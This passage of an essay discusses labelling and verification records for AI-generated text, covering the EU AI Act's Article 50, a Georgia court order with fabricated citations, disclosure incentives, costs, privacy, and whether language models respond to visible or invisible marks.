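The visible warning is the simplest of these marks and one of those that survive best. Developers who clean up scanned books have good reason to keep visible text. *Institutional Books* (2026), for example, describes a procedure that treats invisible spaces from scanning software as noise but deliberately preserves everything a reader can see.

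### Europe's labeling rule

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the output so that machines can detect it. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the act's term for the people and organizations that use those systems, to label AI-written text clearly for human readers if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest.

The labeling duty has a large exception for text that has undergone human review or editorial control, if a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. An institution that adopts AI text can therefore remove the need for a label by reviewing the text and taking editorial responsibility for its publication.

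A signature alone should not be enough to qualify for the exception to the labeling duty. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), reviewers must know the subject and examine the substance, and fact-checking is "a minimum requirement". Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval do not count. If AI makes a substantive change after the review, the exception no longer applies. A publisher that approved a report as carelessly as the judge seems to have approved the order in *Henry County Schools* would therefore still have to label it.

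The exception is reasonable in principle, because an editor who has checked every fact in an AI-written summary has done more for readers than a label would. But outsiders can't see the check. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires publishers without established editorial procedures to adopt a review policy and name whoever is responsible, but doesn't require them to document the review of individual texts. A reader who sees no label can't tell whether a person wrote the text, an expert checked it, or the publisher broke the law. It would be better to replace the label with a short statement of who checked the text and how.

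Consultants' reports may also go unlabelled. Under the guidelines, a consultant needn't label AI-written advice to a client on complying with regulations, because the advice counts as unpublished. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), a company that only distributes other people's AI content is not a deployer. If a European agency published a report like the ones Deloitte wrote for Australia and Newfoundland, the agency might argue that neither it nor the consultant had to label the report. That argument could well fail, because an agency that commissions and publishes a report does more than distribute it.

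Article 50(4) applies to text published on or after August 2, 2026, even if a model wrote it earlier. Providers of older AI systems had until December 2 to comply with the machine-readable marking rule. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

The code of practice is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in June and judged it adequate in July. It requires only a watermark for free-form text, and only if the text is longer than 200 tokens. It acknowledges that such watermarks may be less reliable than those in very long texts. It also allows providers to restrict their detectors to verified experts, which might exclude a court clerk in a small town.

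### What should a mark record?

Haber instead proposes that institutions track which documents contain AI-generated content and record how people verified it. A doctor would document how she verified an AI-assisted diagnosis before it entered a patient's record, and a financial analyst would do the same before using AI research in an official report. This is more useful than a label that only discloses AI use, because the next reader would know what someone had checked.

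The EU code moves slightly in that direction. A task force will explore an interactive version of the EU's AI icon that would show where the content came from and what AI changed. Publishers may also record what kind of review they did, but they don't have to. Senator Grassley asked why the two judges had not marked their replacement rulings "CORRECTED". That label would indicate a ruling's status, which neither Haber's verification records nor the EU icon is designed to show.

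The illustrative record below shows how these ideas would work together for the vacated order in Hannah Payne's case. It is based on facts in the Georgia Supreme Court's opinion, with one column for the day the trial judge's order was dated and another for the day the justices vacated it.

| | September 12, 2025 | May 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Deborah Leslie, assistant district attorney, for the State | Unchanged |
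| AI use | No known disclosure | Leslie admits using AI to draft the proposed order |
| Check before signing | No known result | Leslie admits she did not verify the AI's citations; no known check by the judge |
| *Bryant v. State*, 268 Ga. App. 362 (2004) | No known result | Appears not to exist |
| *Hamm v. State*, 294 Ga. 791 (2014) | No known result | Exists, but does not support the point |
| Nine other faulty citations | No known result | Each either does not exist or does not support the point |
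| Any remaining citations | No known result | No published result |
| Status | In force | Vacated; the trial court must issue a new order that neither side's lawyers prepare |

The real order already contained the first line, which named Leslie as the drafter, and the judge signed it anyway. That helped the justices work out whom to question six months later, but it did not stop the errors. Disclosing the AI use might have helped more, since Payne's lawyer recognized the problem easily once he had a reason to look.

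The results for individual citations would have helped most. A clerk who had to enter a link to *Bryant* would find nothing to link to. A box marked "citations verified" would be much weaker, because a person can tick it without opening any of the cases. Requiring a link wouldn't catch the error with *Hamm*, because that link would work. The form would also have to require the passage that supports the point, and someone would have to read it. The results should be specific because the opinion doesn't name the cases in the nine other faulty citations, so a lawyer who has copied one from the order can't learn from the opinion that it is bad.

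Adding "vacated" to a signed order changes the file and invalidates the signature. The court could instead put a permanent web address in the order before signing it and keep the order's current status there, much as journals do with Crossmark. A copy from September 2025 would then lead readers to the May 2026 ruling. The court could also issue a new signed version with a warning, but it could not replace every copy of the old one.

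### Would people fill it in honestly?

People who don't check a chatbot's work may also fail to disclose that they used one. The intern who worked on the CorMedix opinion told nobody, so Judge Neals didn't know there was anything to disclose.

Missing disclosures could make readers too trusting. Suppose AI helps write 40 of every 100 orders, and lawyers disclose it in half of those. Of the 80 orders without a label, 20, or one in four, contain AI text. A judge who trusts an order because it has no label will miss these. Looking up every citation avoids the problem, because an invented case will fail the search whether or not anyone disclosed using AI.

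Disclosing AI use may hurt honest people. Haber cites a study that found AI disclaimers on political advertisements may reduce trust in the candidates. Judges may not react as voters do, but a lawyer might still leave a label off a sound brief for fear that it would look suspect. Haber also warns that people routinely ignore general warnings about AI errors, so a label could discredit good work and still do little to stop readers from relying on mistakes. A more specific statement, such as that a clerk found and read all ten cases cited in an AI-assisted order, would give readers a reason to trust it.

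Haber suggests protecting professionals from liability for some AI errors if they followed the latest guidelines. If those guidelines required disclosure, the protection would reward honesty, but it wouldn't help someone like Payne.

### Cost and privacy

Signing documents is not very expensive for a state. AALL lists an estimated setup cost of $135,000 to $165,000 for California, plus $40,000 to $70,000 a year, and a cost of $198,912 for Colorado. Arizona expected no fiscal impact. California's legislative lawyers compared five authentication methods and their costs in a 2011 paper, according to the Library of Congress (2013).

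These figures are for publishing laws, which a state can do from one office. Small courts would find it harder to manage secret keys and train staff, so the state should sign orders for them through a shared filing system. If a system that cost as much as Colorado's handled 100,000 orders, it would add about $2 to the cost of each. Looking up the citations would cost far more, but a court should do that even if it never records the result.

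Privacy is a more serious objection to recording how people used AI. A lawyer's prompts may contain a client's secrets, and a judge's may show how the judge was leaning before deciding. The EU code encourages providers to add more detailed information to files but leave out sensitive personal and business details. A court could similarly publish the name of the AI tool and the results of the citation checks while keeping the prompts under seal, but it should not delete the prompts. In the humanities grants case, the surviving prompt and ChatGPT's answers helped McMahon see how the government had chosen the grants.

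### Do AI systems read the marks?

Nobody seems to have shown that a retrieval system gives a text more or less weight because of a signature or a C2PA manifest, or that a developer uses such marks to remove withdrawn records from a training corpus. Under the EU code, providers should keep existing metadata marks when their systems transform marked content, according to the news technology body IPTC (2026). That would help preserve a warning but would not ensure that systems act on it.

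The best evidence that invisible marks can affect a model comes from Li and colleagues, who wanted to help authors find out whether a developer had trained a model on their work. They hid a sequence of invisible characters throughout a set of documents and further trained two open-weight models on a collection that included those documents. They then prompted the models with the first part of the sequence to see if they would complete it. With 40 marked documents, 4% of the collection, the method detected 96.7% of the marks it should have found and raised no false alarms.

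A court system could use this method to learn whether a developer had trained a model on its orders. It would probably need dozens of orders with the same mark, so it could not trace an individual order. The models learned the marks only as patterns to repeat, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a model would treat the text around an invisible "vacated" mark as less reliable.

Invisible marks could even backfire. Li and colleagues note that some procedures for cleaning training data may give text with invisible characters a lower quality score and leave it out. If courts marked only their carefully checked orders, such a filter would remove the better records.

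Models do respond to words they can read. In the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, a source's name in plain text changed which fact a model preferred. Models in Thelwall's test also recognized retracted articles whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", probably because of that word. For withdrawn records, a sentence such as "The Georgia Supreme Court vacated this order on May 5, 2026" is therefore likely to work better than a hidden manifest. It should appear on every page, since a retrieval system may pass along only one passage.
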